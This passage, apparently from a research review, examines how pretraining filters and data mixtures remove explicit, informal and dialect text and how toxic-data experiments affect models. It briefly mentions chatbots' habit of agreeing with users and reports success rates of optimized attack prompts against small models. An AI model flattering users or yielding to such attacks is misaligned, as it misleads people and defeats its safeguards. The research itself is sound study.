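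These figures probably overstate how often filters are wrong. The team deliberately chose more sentences on which the filters and guardrails disagreed, so sentences that any reader would find abusive are likely to be underrepresented. The students agreed with each other 85% of the time, but both usually voted to keep a sentence, so they would often have agreed by chance. Corrected for chance, their agreement was 0.46 on a scale where 1 is perfect. They also had to weigh the harm of removing a text, and one annotator argued for keeping an escort advert because removing it could leave sex workers unrepresented. A developer may reasonably decide differently. Even if the true figure were half as high, the filters would still be removing a lot of text that people would keep.

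C4's list agreed moderately well with two of the guardrails (chance-corrected agreement of about 0.5). The list can therefore remove a kind of sentence from the training data, and a guardrail can block the same kind of sentence if a chatbot still produces it.

### What the filters leave behind

In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) measured how much sexual and otherwise harmful text remains in filtered corpora. They used GPT-4o to label a million pages each from Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb, a newer open corpus. Their labels separate "toxic" pages, such as pornography or incitement to violence, from "topical" ones that discuss the same subjects neutrally, such as sexual health advice.

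| Corpus | Toxic sexual pages | Topical sexual pages | All toxic pages | All topical pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 2.2% | 0.5% | 4.1% | 3.4% |
| C4 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 2.1% | 6.8% |
| FineWeb | 0.9% | 1.4% | 3.9% | 10.6% |

About 0.5% of the pages in C4, or 1.8 million, are toxic sexual pages, a share about three quarters lower than in Common Crawl. Such pages in Common Crawl are mainly explicit pornography, while about half of the toxic sexual material in C4 and FineWeb is subtler, such as racy descriptions of people. Training data from C4 would therefore include a fair amount of suggestive writing but much less that is explicit.

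The word list also appears to remove neutral discussion of sex. In every other category, topical pages, which discuss a subject neutrally, make up a larger share of C4 than of Common Crawl, often about twice as much, because the other filters remove many shopping and junk pages. Topical pages about sex make up 0.5% of both. In FineWeb their share is 1.4%. Mendu and colleagues say that FineWeb uses a keyword filter, but *Toxicity of the Commons* describes it as using a list of web addresses. The higher share fits an address list better, because such a list would remove pornography sites but keep a clinic's website. This evidence is only suggestive, because the corpora also differ in their other filters and in when their pages were collected.

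The labels contain errors. On 491 pages that experts had labelled, GPT-4o found 87% of the toxic sexual pages, and 89% of the pages it gave that label were labelled correctly. The team had chosen the pages to include many harmful ones. Such pages are rare on the ordinary web, so a larger share of the pages flagged there would be false alarms. Perspective found only 51% of all the toxic pages in the same test, so a corpus filtered by a toxicity classifier may still contain a lot of toxic text.

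Mendu and colleagues also built a test called HAVOC, in which a model continues the opening of a web passage. They ran 10,376 openings through six base models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Mistral families. Overall, GPT-4o labelled about 27% of the continuations toxic. The figure was 76% when the opening was already toxic, and 80% for sexual content.

The 76% figure is less informative than it looks because GPT-4o judged the opening and the continuation together, so a toxic opening could lead to a toxic label even if the model continued it innocently. The 12% of cases in which only the continuation was toxic are more informative. They show that these models can clearly produce some explicit text. This includes Gemma 2, although the Gemma family's developers say they filter harmful content out of the pretraining data. The test didn't measure the quality of the text.

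### Explicit Chinese text in chatbot vocabularies

Researchers can't inspect a closed model's corpus, but they can sometimes inspect its vocabulary, the list of tokens the model can read and write. Developers usually build the vocabulary with software that starts from tiny pieces of text and repeatedly merges the most common neighboring pair. A long phrase becomes a single token only if it was very common in the text used to build the vocabulary.

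Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens*, examined GPT-4o's vocabulary, which OpenAI also used for GPT-5. Six experts reviewed its more than 1,600 Chinese tokens of three or more characters and classed 13% as sexual and 28% as related to online gambling. The older GPT-4 vocabulary had no such tokens, and only 0.17% of the long Chinese tokens in DeepSeek-V3's vocabulary were sexual, gambling-related or otherwise junk.

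One of GPT-4o's tokens is the name of a Japanese pornographic actress. Zhang and colleagues estimated from the token's position in the vocabulary that the name was about 2.6 times as common as a polite Chinese word for "hello" and that pages related to her made up around 0.5% of the Chinese training data. To check the estimate, they mixed such pages into an open corpus at that rate and built a new vocabulary, in which the name landed in nearly the same position. This result shows the estimate is possible, but another mixture could produce the same position, and the team says it cannot verify the figure.

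The vocabulary can also differ from the training data, because developers may build it from one sample of text and filter the corpus again before training the model. GPT-4o's behavior gives some reason to suspect this. It could repeat ordinary long Chinese tokens 96% of the time, but the sexual, gambling and other junk tokens only 54% of the time. It correctly explained ordinary tokens 88% of the time and junk tokens 44% of the time. A model that had often seen a phrase throughout training should be able to repeat it. Zhang and colleagues propose instead that the phrases were common in pretraining but absent from post-training. The evidence doesn't settle which explanation is right.

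Even if the explicit text was in the corpus, it may have taught the model little about sexual writing. On one Chinese news site the team examined, a gambling phrase appeared 67 times at the top and bottom of a page of ordinary news. A corpus can contain a lot of such spam but very few erotic stories or frank conversations.

### What developers disclose

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) says the company used classifiers and a word list to find documents likely to contain "inappropriate erotic content" and removed them before pretraining. It doesn't define "inappropriate", so it isn't clear whether a sex scene in a novel would count. *Dolma* (2024) collected what OpenAI had disclosed about GPT-4's data and found nothing about the corpus's size, quality filters or deduplication. Without those details, nobody outside the company can work out how much explicit text remained.

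A year later, OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) listed child sexual abuse material, hateful content, violence and information about weapons of mass destruction among the targets of filtering. The list does not mention ordinary erotica. OpenAI also said that it did most of its effective safety work after pretraining, because filtering alone can't deal with harms that depend on context. This suggests that OpenAI relied more on later training and product rules than on filtering, which matters for the claim that missing text makes chatbots prudish.

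In the 2025 system card for GPT-5, OpenAI said it used classifiers to help prevent the use of "explicit materials such as sexual content involving a minor". The wording could cover all pornography or only the illegal example it gives. In a 2026 system card, OpenAI changed "prevent" to "prevent or reduce", a weaker and probably more accurate claim. OpenAI's summary of GPT-6 Astra's training data, published under the EU's AI Act, lists Common Crawl as a source and mentions "safety filtering" without describing what that removes.

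In its 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5, Anthropic says that it used several methods to clean and filter the training data, "including deduplication and classification", but that sentence doesn't specify what the classifiers looked for. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) lists "not safe for work (NSFW) content" among the material filtered from the corpus. It gives no figures for how much the filter caught or missed.

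Second-hand accounts of these disclosures can be unreliable. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports and listed GPT-4 among the models whose reports did not mention filtering for harm, although OpenAI had described its filter for erotic text. They also say that the developers of Llama 3 detected toxic content without removing it, while *Toxicity of the Commons* says that the Llama 3 data was filtered with a blocklist of web addresses. Both could be true if the developers blocked pornography sites and only labelled toxic text elsewhere.

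On balance, the disclosures support a modest version of the claim that explicit text is missing. Several developers say they remove or reduce it, but none of the statements above shows that they have removed all of it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives reasons to doubt that anyone could, including the cost of filtering, filtering errors, the number of languages on the web, and the need to judge from context whether a text is harmful.

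### From removed text to lost ability

Dodge and colleagues wrote that the removals would directly cause models to perform poorly on text by and about minorities, but they didn't train a model to check. Mendu and colleagues, and Stranisci and Hardmeier, also left the effect on trained models to future work.

It is hard to estimate a filter's effect on a model from its removal rate. C4's blocklist removed 42% of the pages in African American English. Kandpal and colleagues found that a tenfold change in the number of relevant documents changed accuracy on quiz facts by about 10 points. If dialect followed the same curve, a 42% cut would lower accuracy by only about 2 points. But dialect may not behave like quiz facts, and the pages removed may have been the most informal ones, so the real loss could be much larger or smaller.

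C4's rule deletes every page that contains a listed word, so the removal rate for those words is 100%. A model trained only on C4 would never have encountered them, except misspelled, and could not have learned how people use them in a joke or an insult. Its training text would still include euphemisms, racy descriptions and some neutral writing about sex. Experiments that train models with and without the filtered text could measure how much a model learns from what remains.

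## Audits of quality filters and data mixtures

Blocklists and toxicity classifiers target particular kinds of text, but quality filters often remove most of the corpus, so whoever defines a good page has a lot of influence over which registers a model learns from. If training corpora are mostly corporate text, that should show up in the pages these filters keep.

### How much of a web corpus is corporate

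Wettig and colleagues applied their topic and format labels to a 200-billion-token sample of Common Crawl, giving each page one of each. Topics include Health, Religion, Social Life and Adult, and formats include tutorials, press releases and comment threads. An erotic short story would be labeled Adult by topic and Creative Writing by format.

Large Llama models labelled the examples used to train a much smaller classifier. On pages where the largest model was confident, the classifier matched its topic label 93.5% of the time and its format label 91.8% of the time. Agreement fell to 80.5% for the worst format, so small differences between small categories don't mean much.

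Labelling format separately is useful because automatic grouping mostly misses it. When the team used an algorithm to group pages by similarity, the groups matched the topics moderately well (0.46, where 1 is a perfect match) but barely matched the formats (0.13). A developer who uses groups like these to balance a corpus will balance its topics but may not notice changes in its mix of formats.

Five of the formats fit the earlier definition of corporate text: product pages (11.5% of the sample), organizational news such as press releases (3.4%), "about us" pages (1.7%), customer support (0.8%) and legal notices (0.6%). Their combined 18% overstates the corporate share, because these categories also include pages from universities, charities and government agencies. A very generous count would add FAQs, spam and adverts, and every catalog, sitemap and page of search results, for a total of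 28.5%.

Personal blogs are the largest single format, at 22.9%. Some are surely disguised marketing, but even if half were, a generous estimate of the corporate share would reach only 40%. So this corpus was not mostly corporate, even before any quality filter.

### What two quality filters keep

Wettig and colleagues then applied two widely used filters to the same sample and kept the 30 billion tokens that each scored highest, about 15% of the sample. FineWeb-Edu's filter is a small model trained to reproduce a larger model's ratings of how educational a page is. DCLM-fasttext uses single words and pairs of neighboring words to score text by how closely it resembles a reference collection made up mostly of GPT-4 conversations.

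| Category | Before filtering | FineWeb-Edu | DCLM-fasttext |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (topic) | 1.1% | 0.0% | 1.3% |
| Social Life (topic) | 4.8% | 1.3% | 4.4% |
| Creative Writing | 1.9% | 1.3% | 5.4% |
| Comment Section | 8.3% | 4.4% | 12.4% |
| Personal Blog | 22.9% | 16.2% | 26.0% |
| Product Page | 11.5% | 4.1% | 2.8% |
| Organizational news | 3.4% | 2.6% | 0.6% |
| Academic Writing | 2.7% | 9.7% | 4.9% |

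Both filters cut commercial text heavily, the opposite of what people who complain about corporate training data would expect. The five corporate formats fall from 18% of the corpus to about 9% with FineWeb-Edu and 4% with DCLM.

The filters treat nearly all informal content differently. FineWeb-Edu removed almost all adult pages, although its developers selected only for educational value. It also cut Entertainment from 8.1% to 1.6% and Games from 3.0% to 0.6%. DCLM left the adult share about the same, raised the share of comment threads by half and nearly tripled the share of fiction. Each filter kept 15% of the tokens overall, so the changes in share imply that DCLM kept about 43% of the creative writing and under 4% of the product pages, while FineWeb-Edu kept about 4% of the pages on social life.

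FineWeb-Edu increases the share of expository text (encyclopedia-style articles, essays and other long nonfiction, academic writing and tutorials) from 16.5% of the corpus to 45.3%. A model trained on this mixture might well sound stiff, but it would have learned that from textbooks and reference works rather than from press releases.

DCLM's filter selects text for its resemblance to chatbot conversations, so a story or comment that passes may already read a little like a chatbot's answer. Format labels don't capture this resemblance. A base model may pick up some of a chatbot's style from its pretraining corpus, before any post-training, though Wettig and colleagues did not test for this.

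### The cost in breadth

Developers use these filters because they improve scores on the usual tests. Wettig and colleagues trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on each version of the corpus and tested them on nine question-answering benchmarks. The average score was 51.6 without a quality filter, 54.2 with FineWeb-Edu, and 55.1 with DCLM.

Perplexity on general web text got worse at the same time. The team measured it on about a billion tokens that they had set aside from the corpus before applying either quality filter. The model trained without a quality filter had a perplexity of 12.1, compared with 14.7 for FineWeb-Edu and 14.0 for DCLM. This means the typical probability that a model gave to the correct next token fell from about 8.3% to 6.8% with FineWeb-Edu and 7.1% with DCLM.

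Most of this loss came from which pages each filter chose within a topic and format, not from the changes in the table. Models trained on data that matched only each filter's topic and format shares had perplexities of 12.9 and 12.5, so the shares account for less than a third of the increase for FineWeb-Edu and about a fifth for DCLM. A filter selects some blogs over other blogs and some comment threads over others, so a corpus can keep a healthy share of personal blogs and still lose many of the ways people write them.

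Perplexity is a rough measure of this, though. Some of the set-aside text is spam, which a chatbot doesn't need to predict well. Any model also does best on text like its training data, so some increase was inevitable. The average doesn't show whether perplexity rose more for slang and jokes than for shopping pages.

The individual benchmark scores are a better hint. FineWeb-Edu raised scores on school science questions by 8 to 10 points. But scores fell from 57.5 to 56.0 on HellaSwag, where a model picks the sensible continuation of an everyday scene, from 71.3 to 69.9 on a test of practical physical knowledge, and from 49.9 to 47.9 on a test of social situations. The drops are small and could partly be noise, but all three tests concern ordinary life. DCLM, which keeps more informal text, raised scores on two of these tests and lowered the score on the physical one by 0.8 points.

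### How the choice of benchmark sets the mixture

A developer can also set the shares directly. Wettig and colleagues did this using RegMix. They trained 512 very small models, each on a different random blend of the 24 topics, and measured how well each one predicted the correct answers to a benchmark. They then fitted a statistical model to these results to estimate the score of any blend, and searched for the blend with the best estimated score. They repeated the process for formats.

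They did this for two benchmarks with very different content, HellaSwag and MMLU, a large set of exam-style questions on academic and professional subjects. These are some of the shares that the method recommended:

| Category | Original corpus | For MMLU | For HellaSwag | For both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science & Technology | 4.1% | 26.3% | 2.3% | 25.5% |
| Social Life | 4.8% | 0.1% | 6.1% | 5.1% |
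| Adult | 1.1% | 0.0% | 2.7% | 0.9% |
| Academic Writing | 2.7% | 16.8% | 1.9% | 16.9% |
| Tutorial | 3.6% | 5.3% | 20.2% | 20.3% |
| Creative Writing | 1.9% | 0.4% | 1.0% | 0.3% |

A developer who chose a data mixture only to improve MMLU scores would unintentionally remove nearly all writing about friends, families and sex. Doing the same for HellaSwag would more than double the share of adult pages. It isn't obvious why adult pages would help with HellaSwag, and the effect may not be real, since Wettig and colleagues warn that the recommended shares are sensitive to noise.

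Fiction does badly in every version. Neither benchmark tests story writing, so the method favors stories only as far as they help with multiple-choice questions. A mild penalty for moving away from the original corpus keeps the shares from going to extremes, but creative writing still lost more than four fifths of its share in the combined mixture.

### Olmo 3's recipe

Ettinger and colleagues used a more elaborate version of this approach for Olmo 3. Their pipeline shows where a real corpus can lose explicit and informal pages.

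The address blocklist, which matched banned words and parts of words, removed 2.3 billion documents, or 0.9% of the crawl, but a good deal of explicit material got past it. *Dolma3*, an outside project's catalog of the cleaned corpus, includes a preview of pages that the Olmo 3 team's classifier labeled Adult Content. About a third of those pages are spam or adverts, and about a fifth are creative writing, much of it from the large erotica site Literotica. The classifier also mislabeled some pages, including one from a software company's staff handbook and one from a Catholic website. A companion set of text samples, also called *Dolma3*, contains a forum post by someone worried about having no sex drive and a petition for an erotic category in a romance-writing prize. Lowering the weight of this topic would therefore reduce amateur erotica and frank personal discussion along with pornographic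 spam.

These catalogs describe the pool of text before mixing. The *Dolma 3 Pool* page from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) warns that the pool differs from the data the models trained on.

For the recipe, Ettinger and colleagues divided web pages into 480 groups by topic and quality band, but not by format. They could therefore set how much text about social life to include, but not how much of it should be chat, advice columns or fiction.

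To choose the topic shares, the team used trial models with 30 million parameters, each trained on 3 billion tokens. As a rule of thumb, they trained about five of these models for every category in the blend. *Olmix* (Chen, Murray and colleagues, 2026) describes the method in detail and tests whether models this small are a reliable guide. Models with at least 15 million parameters ranked blends in nearly the same order as models with a billion parameters, while models with only a million were much less reliable.

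The score for each trial model was its average bits per byte on a set of benchmark answers:

bits per byte = −log₂(probability of the correct answer) / (length of the answer in bytes)

Chen and colleagues averaged bits per byte over 52 tasks in mathematics, programming and commonsense question answering. A model scores 1 bit per byte if it gives a ten-byte answer a probability of 1 in 1,024, and lower scores are better. The Olmo 3 team's wider test suite also measures how well a model predicts difficult words in real chatbot conversations, but the three areas that Chen and colleagues list for choosing the mixture don't include conversation.

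The method is appealing because it can shorten training considerably. In one experiment by Chen and colleagues, a model trained on the best mixture needed about a third as many steps to match the final performance of a model trained on the natural proportions.

Ettinger and colleagues also produced separate mixtures for question answering, mathematics and code benchmarks, and trained a billion-parameter model on each. Measured against the natural proportions, Olmo 3's compromise mixture achieved 93% of the code mixture's gain on code and 77% of the mathematics mixture's gain on mathematics, but only 49% of the question-answering mixture's gain on question answering. So the mixture favors code and mathematics even among the skills the team chose to measure. A developer who added a good test of casual dialogue could presumably use the same method to bring casual dialogue back into the mixture.

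The topic shares fix how many tokens to take from each topic, and a second rule decides which pages supply them. If x is a page's quality rank within its topic, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, the average number of times a page at that rank appears is

f(x) = C(x − 0.4)^p e^(λ(x − 0.4)) for x ≥ 0.4, and 0 below that

The team solved for C, p and λ in each topic so that the total matched the mixture's target and no quality band appeared more than seven times on average. If the mixture called for half of the available text on some topic, then with p = 2 and λ = 0, the best twentieth of the pages would appear about 2.3 times each. Pages just above the middle would have roughly a one in nine chance of appearing, and the bottom 40% would never appear, so the topic would lose much more than half of its variety.

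The quality score comes from a classifier much like DCLM's. Its examples of good text were two collections of chatbot conversations built for training, a million real conversations between users and ChatGPT, and answers from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. Its examples of ordinary text came from the web at large. The classifier probably gives a clear explanation of how to apologize to a friend a higher score than the friends' actual argument, which is full of half-sentences and private jokes.

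In the team's tests, a model trained with the best pages repeated scored better on question answering, mathematics and code than models trained on the same amount of data from only the top 5%, 10%, 30% or 50% of pages. This method also spreads training over more of the quality range than a strict cutoff at the top would.

Ettinger and colleagues show the topic shares of the final mixture in a chart, so the surest way to get an exact weight for Adult Content is to count the pages in the public training mixture. Even a weight of zero would not have removed all explicit text, because the team's topic classifier found only 57.5% of the adult pages in a test on 20,000 pages. Adult pages it missed would have entered the corpus under other topics, at those topics' weights.

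### Whose writing the filters keep

A filter that favors text resembling a reference collection also favors people who write like that collection. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) tested this by rebuilding the quality filter that OpenAI had described for GPT-3. The rebuilt filter is a simple classifier trained to distinguish books, Wikipedia and OpenWebText (a collection of web pages) from a random sample of Common Crawl. Each short sequence of words in a document raises or lowers the document's score, depending on which of the two groups the sequence is more typical of.

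The researchers then scored articles from US high-school newspapers, which are a good basis for comparison because their writers are of similar age and are trying to do the same job. Newspapers from larger schools in wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas were more likely to count as high quality. The scores also didn't match other reasonable ideas of quality, such as whether a news source is factual or whether a book has won literary acclaim. GPT-3's filter is old, and FineWeb-Edu and DCLM define quality differently. But these newer filters also depend on somebody's examples or ratings, so they could easily have a similar bias that favors different sources.

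In 2024, Lucy and colleagues studied quality filters using the "about me" pages on which website owners describe themselves. According to Wettig and colleagues, this let them measure which topics, regions and occupations the filters amplify or suppress. Lucy and colleagues found that some quality filters behave much like topic filters, which is consistent with how FineWeb-Edu changed the shares in the first table.

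The effect of learned quality filters on dialect is harder to assess. The losses of African American English that Dodge and colleagues measured in C4 came from a word list, and C4's developers did not use a learned filter, which might have removed more. A classifier based on word sequences is likely to give lower scores to text with spellings and grammar that are rare in its reference texts, even when the content is excellent. The penalty should be larger when the reference texts come from Wikipedia than when they include Reddit posts.

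### The absence of everyday speech

All of these audits start from text that someone put on the web. *AI Learns Language from Skewed Sources*, an essay on the security expert Bruce Schneier's website, argues that this text is already a badly skewed sample. Most human language is unscripted conversation, and language models get very little of it. They learn speech mainly from the polished scripts of films and television, and informal writing from social media, where people are often nastier than they are face to face.

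The essay compares this with surviving Latin text. Cicero wrote roughly a tenth of it, but his work contains 70% of the surviving uses of the Roman word for "republic". Modern readers therefore probably overestimate how much ordinary Romans thought about the republic. A model trained on the web could learn a similarly distorted picture of how people talk.

The figures from Wettig and colleagues partly support this. Their Audio Transcript format, which covers interviews, podcasts, lectures, court hearings and films, makes up 2.5% of their sample, or about 5 billion tokens. That is a lot of spoken language, probably enough for a model to learn how people hesitate, interrupt and correct themselves. Very little of it would be private conversation, though, and people talk differently in a podcast or a courtroom than at home with a sibling. So the essay is convincing about everyday talk but less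 so about speech in general.

Filtering also changes this share. DCLM doubled it to 5.1%, while FineWeb-Edu cut it to 1.7%. In the mixture that RegMix recommended for MMLU and HellaSwag together, transcripts made up only 0.1%. A developer who wanted more natural dialogue could recover some of it by choosing a different filter, without recording phone calls. The essay mentions a startup that pays people for such recordings, and notes that doing this at scale would raise serious privacy problems.

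The essay's main example of the result is less persuasive. When a user tells ChatGPT "I hate Beth!", the chatbot validates the feeling, offers to listen and asks what is going on, at far greater length than a friend would. But a model trained on thousands of film scripts has had plenty of short, rude replies to learn from, so the counselor's tone is at least as likely to come from post-training. The essay itself attributes chatbots' habit of agreeing with users to instructions rather than to a lack of speech in the training data. Testing whether missing speech explains the tone would require two models with the same post-training, one of them also trained on a large collection of real conversations.

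### Training on one register at a time

Experiments that vary the register of the training text come closer to showing cause and effect. In one such experiment, Wettig and colleagues changed only the share of each format and chose pages within each format at random. The average benchmark score rose from 51.6 to 53.4, almost as much as when they changed only the topics. Format mattered more than topic on HellaSwag, which tests predictions about everyday scenes. Changing the formats raised the score from 57.5 to 60.9, while changing the topics lowered it to 56.2.

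*Register Always Matters* compares registers more directly by training small models on a single register each. Models trained on news performed poorly, while those trained on opinion, a category that includes reviews and opinion blogs, did surprisingly well. FineWeb-Edu cut user reviews from 1.9% of the corpus to 0.2%, so filtering for educational value may remove text that is useful even for ordinary benchmarks.

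These scores measure whether a model answers questions correctly, so a model trained on opinion blogs could score well without writing livelier prose. They are still evidence against the idea that limiting a corpus to one respectable register is good for a model. A model trained on the whole unfiltered collection scored higher than every model trained on a single register, and training on a combination of opinion, how-to instructions and informational descriptions produced even better results.

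## Experiments with and without toxic text

C4's word list gives a model almost no chance to learn the listed words. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* compared a model trained on C4 with the list applied to one trained on C4 without it. Given harmless openings from web pages, each model generated 25 continuations per opening. Perspective classed at least one continuation as toxic for 41.8% of the openings when the model was trained without the list, and still did for 31.8% when the list was applied.

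The two models had the same design and trained for the same number of steps, so the difference must come from the data or from chance. But like most models in this kind of experiment, both are small. They have between 1 and 2 billion parameters, far fewer than commercial chatbots. Gu and colleagues found that larger models can learn rarer facts, so a large model might learn plenty about insults from the few that a filter misses. Filtering would then do less to prevent a large model from writing toxic text, and would also do less damage to its ability to recognize such text.

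### Light and heavy filters

The word-list test was part of a project with 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters each. The team used some of them to test the effect of the data's age or of leaving out a whole source, such as books. To test toxicity filters, they used Perspective to score every page's toxicity from 0 to 1 and removed pages above a threshold, which ranged from 0.95 (light filtering) to 0.3 (heavy filtering). They also tried an inverse filter, which removed the least toxic pages.

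The team then fine-tuned each model to detect hateful or offensive text. The detection score is the chance, in percent, that a model ranks a random toxic example above a random harmless one, so guessing would score 50. The table shows the results for C4, with detection scores averaged over four tests.

| Version of C4 | Data kept | Harmless openings with a toxic continuation | Toxic openings with a toxic continuation | Detection | Change in question answering |
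|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least toxic pages removed | 92% | 49.6% | 87.8% | 90.1 | +1.7% |
| Unfiltered | 100% | 41.8% | 84.6% | 88.9 | 0 |
| Light filter (0.95) | 98% | 41.9% | 84.3% | 88.3 | +0.2% |
| Medium filter (0.7) | 86% | 34.8% | 71.3% | 87.5 | −1.2% |
| Heavy filter (0.3) | 61% | 19.8% | 55.0% | 84.3 | −2.7% |
| Word list | 79% | 31.8% | 74.7% | 87.3 | – |

The light filter had almost no effect on toxic output. The heavy filter more than halved the share of harmless openings that led to toxic text, but the model still produced toxic text at least once for most toxic openings. These percentages look high partly because an opening counts if just one of its 25 continuations is toxic. If every continuation had a 2% chance of being toxic, about 40% of openings would produce at least one toxic continuation.

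Heavy filtering lowered detection scores by 4.5 points on average, but the loss varied a lot between tests. The score fell from 84.2 to 75.6 on one set of examples designed to fool classifiers, but by less than a point on ToxiGen.

The team trained each version only once, so small differences are hard to interpret. The paper's two sets of scores for unfiltered C4 differ by up to 1.9 points on a single test, although their averages are within about 0.1 points of each other. The drop in average score from the heavy filter is therefore probably real, but the light filter's 0.6-point drop may not be.

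Having less data may contribute to the drop in question answering, but it also matters which pages are removed. A quality filter that removed 27% of C4 raised these scores by 1.2%, while a toxicity filter that removed 24% lowered them by 2.0%. The pages that Perspective rated as highly toxic, some of which are presumably fiction, were about two and a half times as long as the average page, and the quality classifier tended to rate them higher than less toxic pages.

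### Do quality filters increase toxic output?

The same paper reports that quality filtering makes models write more toxic text. The experiments used the quality classifier from Google's GLaM and PaLM models, which favors text resembling Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites. Filtering at four thresholds raised a combined score for toxic output by 7% to 11%.

This finding is weaker than it looks. The combined score averages the relative changes on three tests, and much of the increase comes from prompts that mention gender, race or religion. On those prompts, the rate of toxic responses rose from 3.4% to between 3.8% and 4.3%, with margins of error of 0.6 to 0.8 points. But the rate was 3.9% in the other set of results for unfiltered C4, and most of the increase on this test disappears if that figure is the baseline.

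The share of harmless openings that led to toxic text also rose, from 41.8% to between 44.0% and 46.0%. The filter may have caused this rise, but removing the *highest*-quality pages raised the share too, to 44.3%. Every comparison uses the same unfiltered model, so if that model happened to produce unusually little toxic text, all the filters would look worse than they are. It is safer to conclude only that this quality filter didn't make the model's language less toxic.

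It seemed to improve detection slightly, by up to 1.6 points on average. A caption in the paper gives the opposite result, but the scores below it show an increase at three of the four thresholds.

Books may help explain why quality and clean language don't go together. In the Pile, an open corpus built from 22 sources, books had the most profane and sexual content but also high quality scores. Leaving books out removed 7% of the data and lowered the combined toxic-output score by 6%. It also lowered question-answering scores by 2.7%, as much as the heavy toxicity filter did on C4.

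### Earlier findings on dialect

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) trained models on C4 filtered to different degrees. Their strictest filter kept only 22% of the documents and cut the share of harmless prompts that led to a toxic continuation from 44% to 17%. Using a separate classifier to check the outputs of the model trained on unfiltered C4, and generating a new output whenever one was flagged as toxic, cut that share to 5%. Human raters also found that these methods reduced toxicity. But the models became worse at handling text about marginalized groups and text in their dialects.

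*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) found a similar problem with methods that developers apply after pretraining. One method doubled GPT-2's perplexity on harmless tweets in White-aligned English but quadrupled it on harmless tweets that mentioned minority identities. Crowdworkers also found that the treated models went off topic more when they continued tweets in African American English. Xu and colleagues blame the labelled examples that these methods rely on, in which annotators had often marked the dialect itself as toxic. A model can therefore get worse at a dialect even if its pretraining corpus included plenty of it.

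### Adding text from 4chan

Most filtering experiments change the amount of data as well as its content. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) largely avoided this problem by adding toxic text to a fixed amount of clean text. They took the toxic text from the forum 4chan's "politically incorrect" board, which is notorious for racist abuse. They trained 1-billion-parameter models on about 20 billion tokens of C4, plus enough 4chan posts to make up 0%, 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% or 25% of the data, and trained each version twice.

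Their hypothesis concerns how a model stores concepts. Researchers often treat a concept as a direction in the space of a model's internal activity. A model has more concepts than dimensions, so some directions must overlap. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of concept i as

E_i = max over j ≠ i of |v_i · v_j|

where v_i and v_j are directions of length 1. The value is 0 if a concept's direction is at right angles to all the others, and 1 if it lies along the same line as another. If "toxic" overlaps heavily with "angry", say, then suppressing toxicity will also suppress harmless anger.

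The team first tested this on a tiny model that had to fit 12 artificial patterns into four dimensions. When one group of patterns was rare in the training data, those patterns were more entangled than the others. Adding more examples reduced the difference.

In the larger models, the team trained simple classifiers to tell toxic from harmless text using the activity of individual attention heads, the components that pass information between words. The classifiers were on average roughly one percentage point more accurate in the model with 25% 4chan data than in the clean one. More heads also separated the two kinds of text very well, which was the more useful change.

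Li and colleagues then used steering, which shifts the activity of the 30 chosen heads away from the toxic direction while the model writes. The table compares the clean model with the one trained on 10% 4chan data. Toxicity scores run from 0 to 100. Perplexity, calculated from the losses in the paper, measures the damage to ordinary writing.

| Model and treatment | Toxicity on ToxiGen prompts | Toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts | Perplexity |
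|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, untreated | 41.4 | 31.2 | 13.5 |
| 10% 4chan, untreated | 49.5 | 46.1 | 13.7 |
| Clean, weak steering | 36.3 | 24.8 | 13.9 |
| 10% 4chan, weak steering | 16.3 | 20.1 | 14.2 |
| Clean, strong steering | 19.8 | 13.3 | 17.8 |
| 10% 4chan, medium steering | 8.2 | 14.3 | 17.3 |
| 10% 4chan, strong steering | 2.6 | 7.1 | 25.3 |
| Clean, preference tuning | 38.9 | 29.7 | 15.0 |
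| 10% 4chan, preference tuning | 27.5 | 13.0 | 15.3 |

Before steering, the 4chan model was more toxic than the clean model. After weak steering it was less toxic than the clean model on both tests, with little damage to its writing. Strong steering made it the least toxic of all but nearly doubled its perplexity. At high strength, it is fairer to compare the two models at matched perplexity, with medium steering for the 4chan model and strong steering for the clean one. In that comparison, the 4chan model did much better on ToxiGen and slightly worse on RealToxicityPrompts.

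Preference tuning reduced toxicity far more in the 4chan model than in the clean one, whereas supervised fine-tuning left the two within about two points of each other. The preference tuning result matters most for chatbots, because developers commonly use that method and few use steering. With most treatments, the benefit of adding 4chan data peaked when it made up around 10% or 15% of the training data, then shrank at higher shares.

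The researchers also attacked the models with prompts optimized to produce harmful answers. Without steering, the attacks succeeded about 80% of the time on both models. With strong steering, they succeeded 46% of the time on the clean model and 38.5% on the 4chan model, a gap of 15 prompts out of 200 that could easily be due to chance. Nobody appears to have repeated the 4chan experiment with larger models, so 10% may not be the right proportion for them.

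### Reading toxic text without learning to write it

Ordinary pretraining teaches a model to understand a text and to write it at the same time. Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) separated the two in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*. They took OLMo 1B, whose corpus had already been filtered for toxicity, and replaced about 5% of its last 4 billion training tokens with Reddit documents that had failed the filter.

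In the main version of the method, the model reads the toxic words but receives no penalty for failing to predict them. It still has to predict the harmless words that follow. Understanding an insult helps it predict a reply such as "that's a horrible thing to say".

Training on the Reddit documents in the usual way made the model better at recognizing toxic comments but also made its output much more toxic. The new method improved recognition even more and increased toxic output much less. Training on only the harmless sentences from the same documents didn't improve recognition, so the gain came from the toxic sentences, not from Reddit's general style.

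A second version of the method penalized the model for predicting toxic words. This made it worse at predicting harmless Reddit text, with a perplexity of 17.9 compared with 17.2 for the model trained on only the harmless sentences. The difference is modest, but it shows that trying to suppress abuse can also push a model away from casual language.

### Filtering, rewriting, refusals and labels

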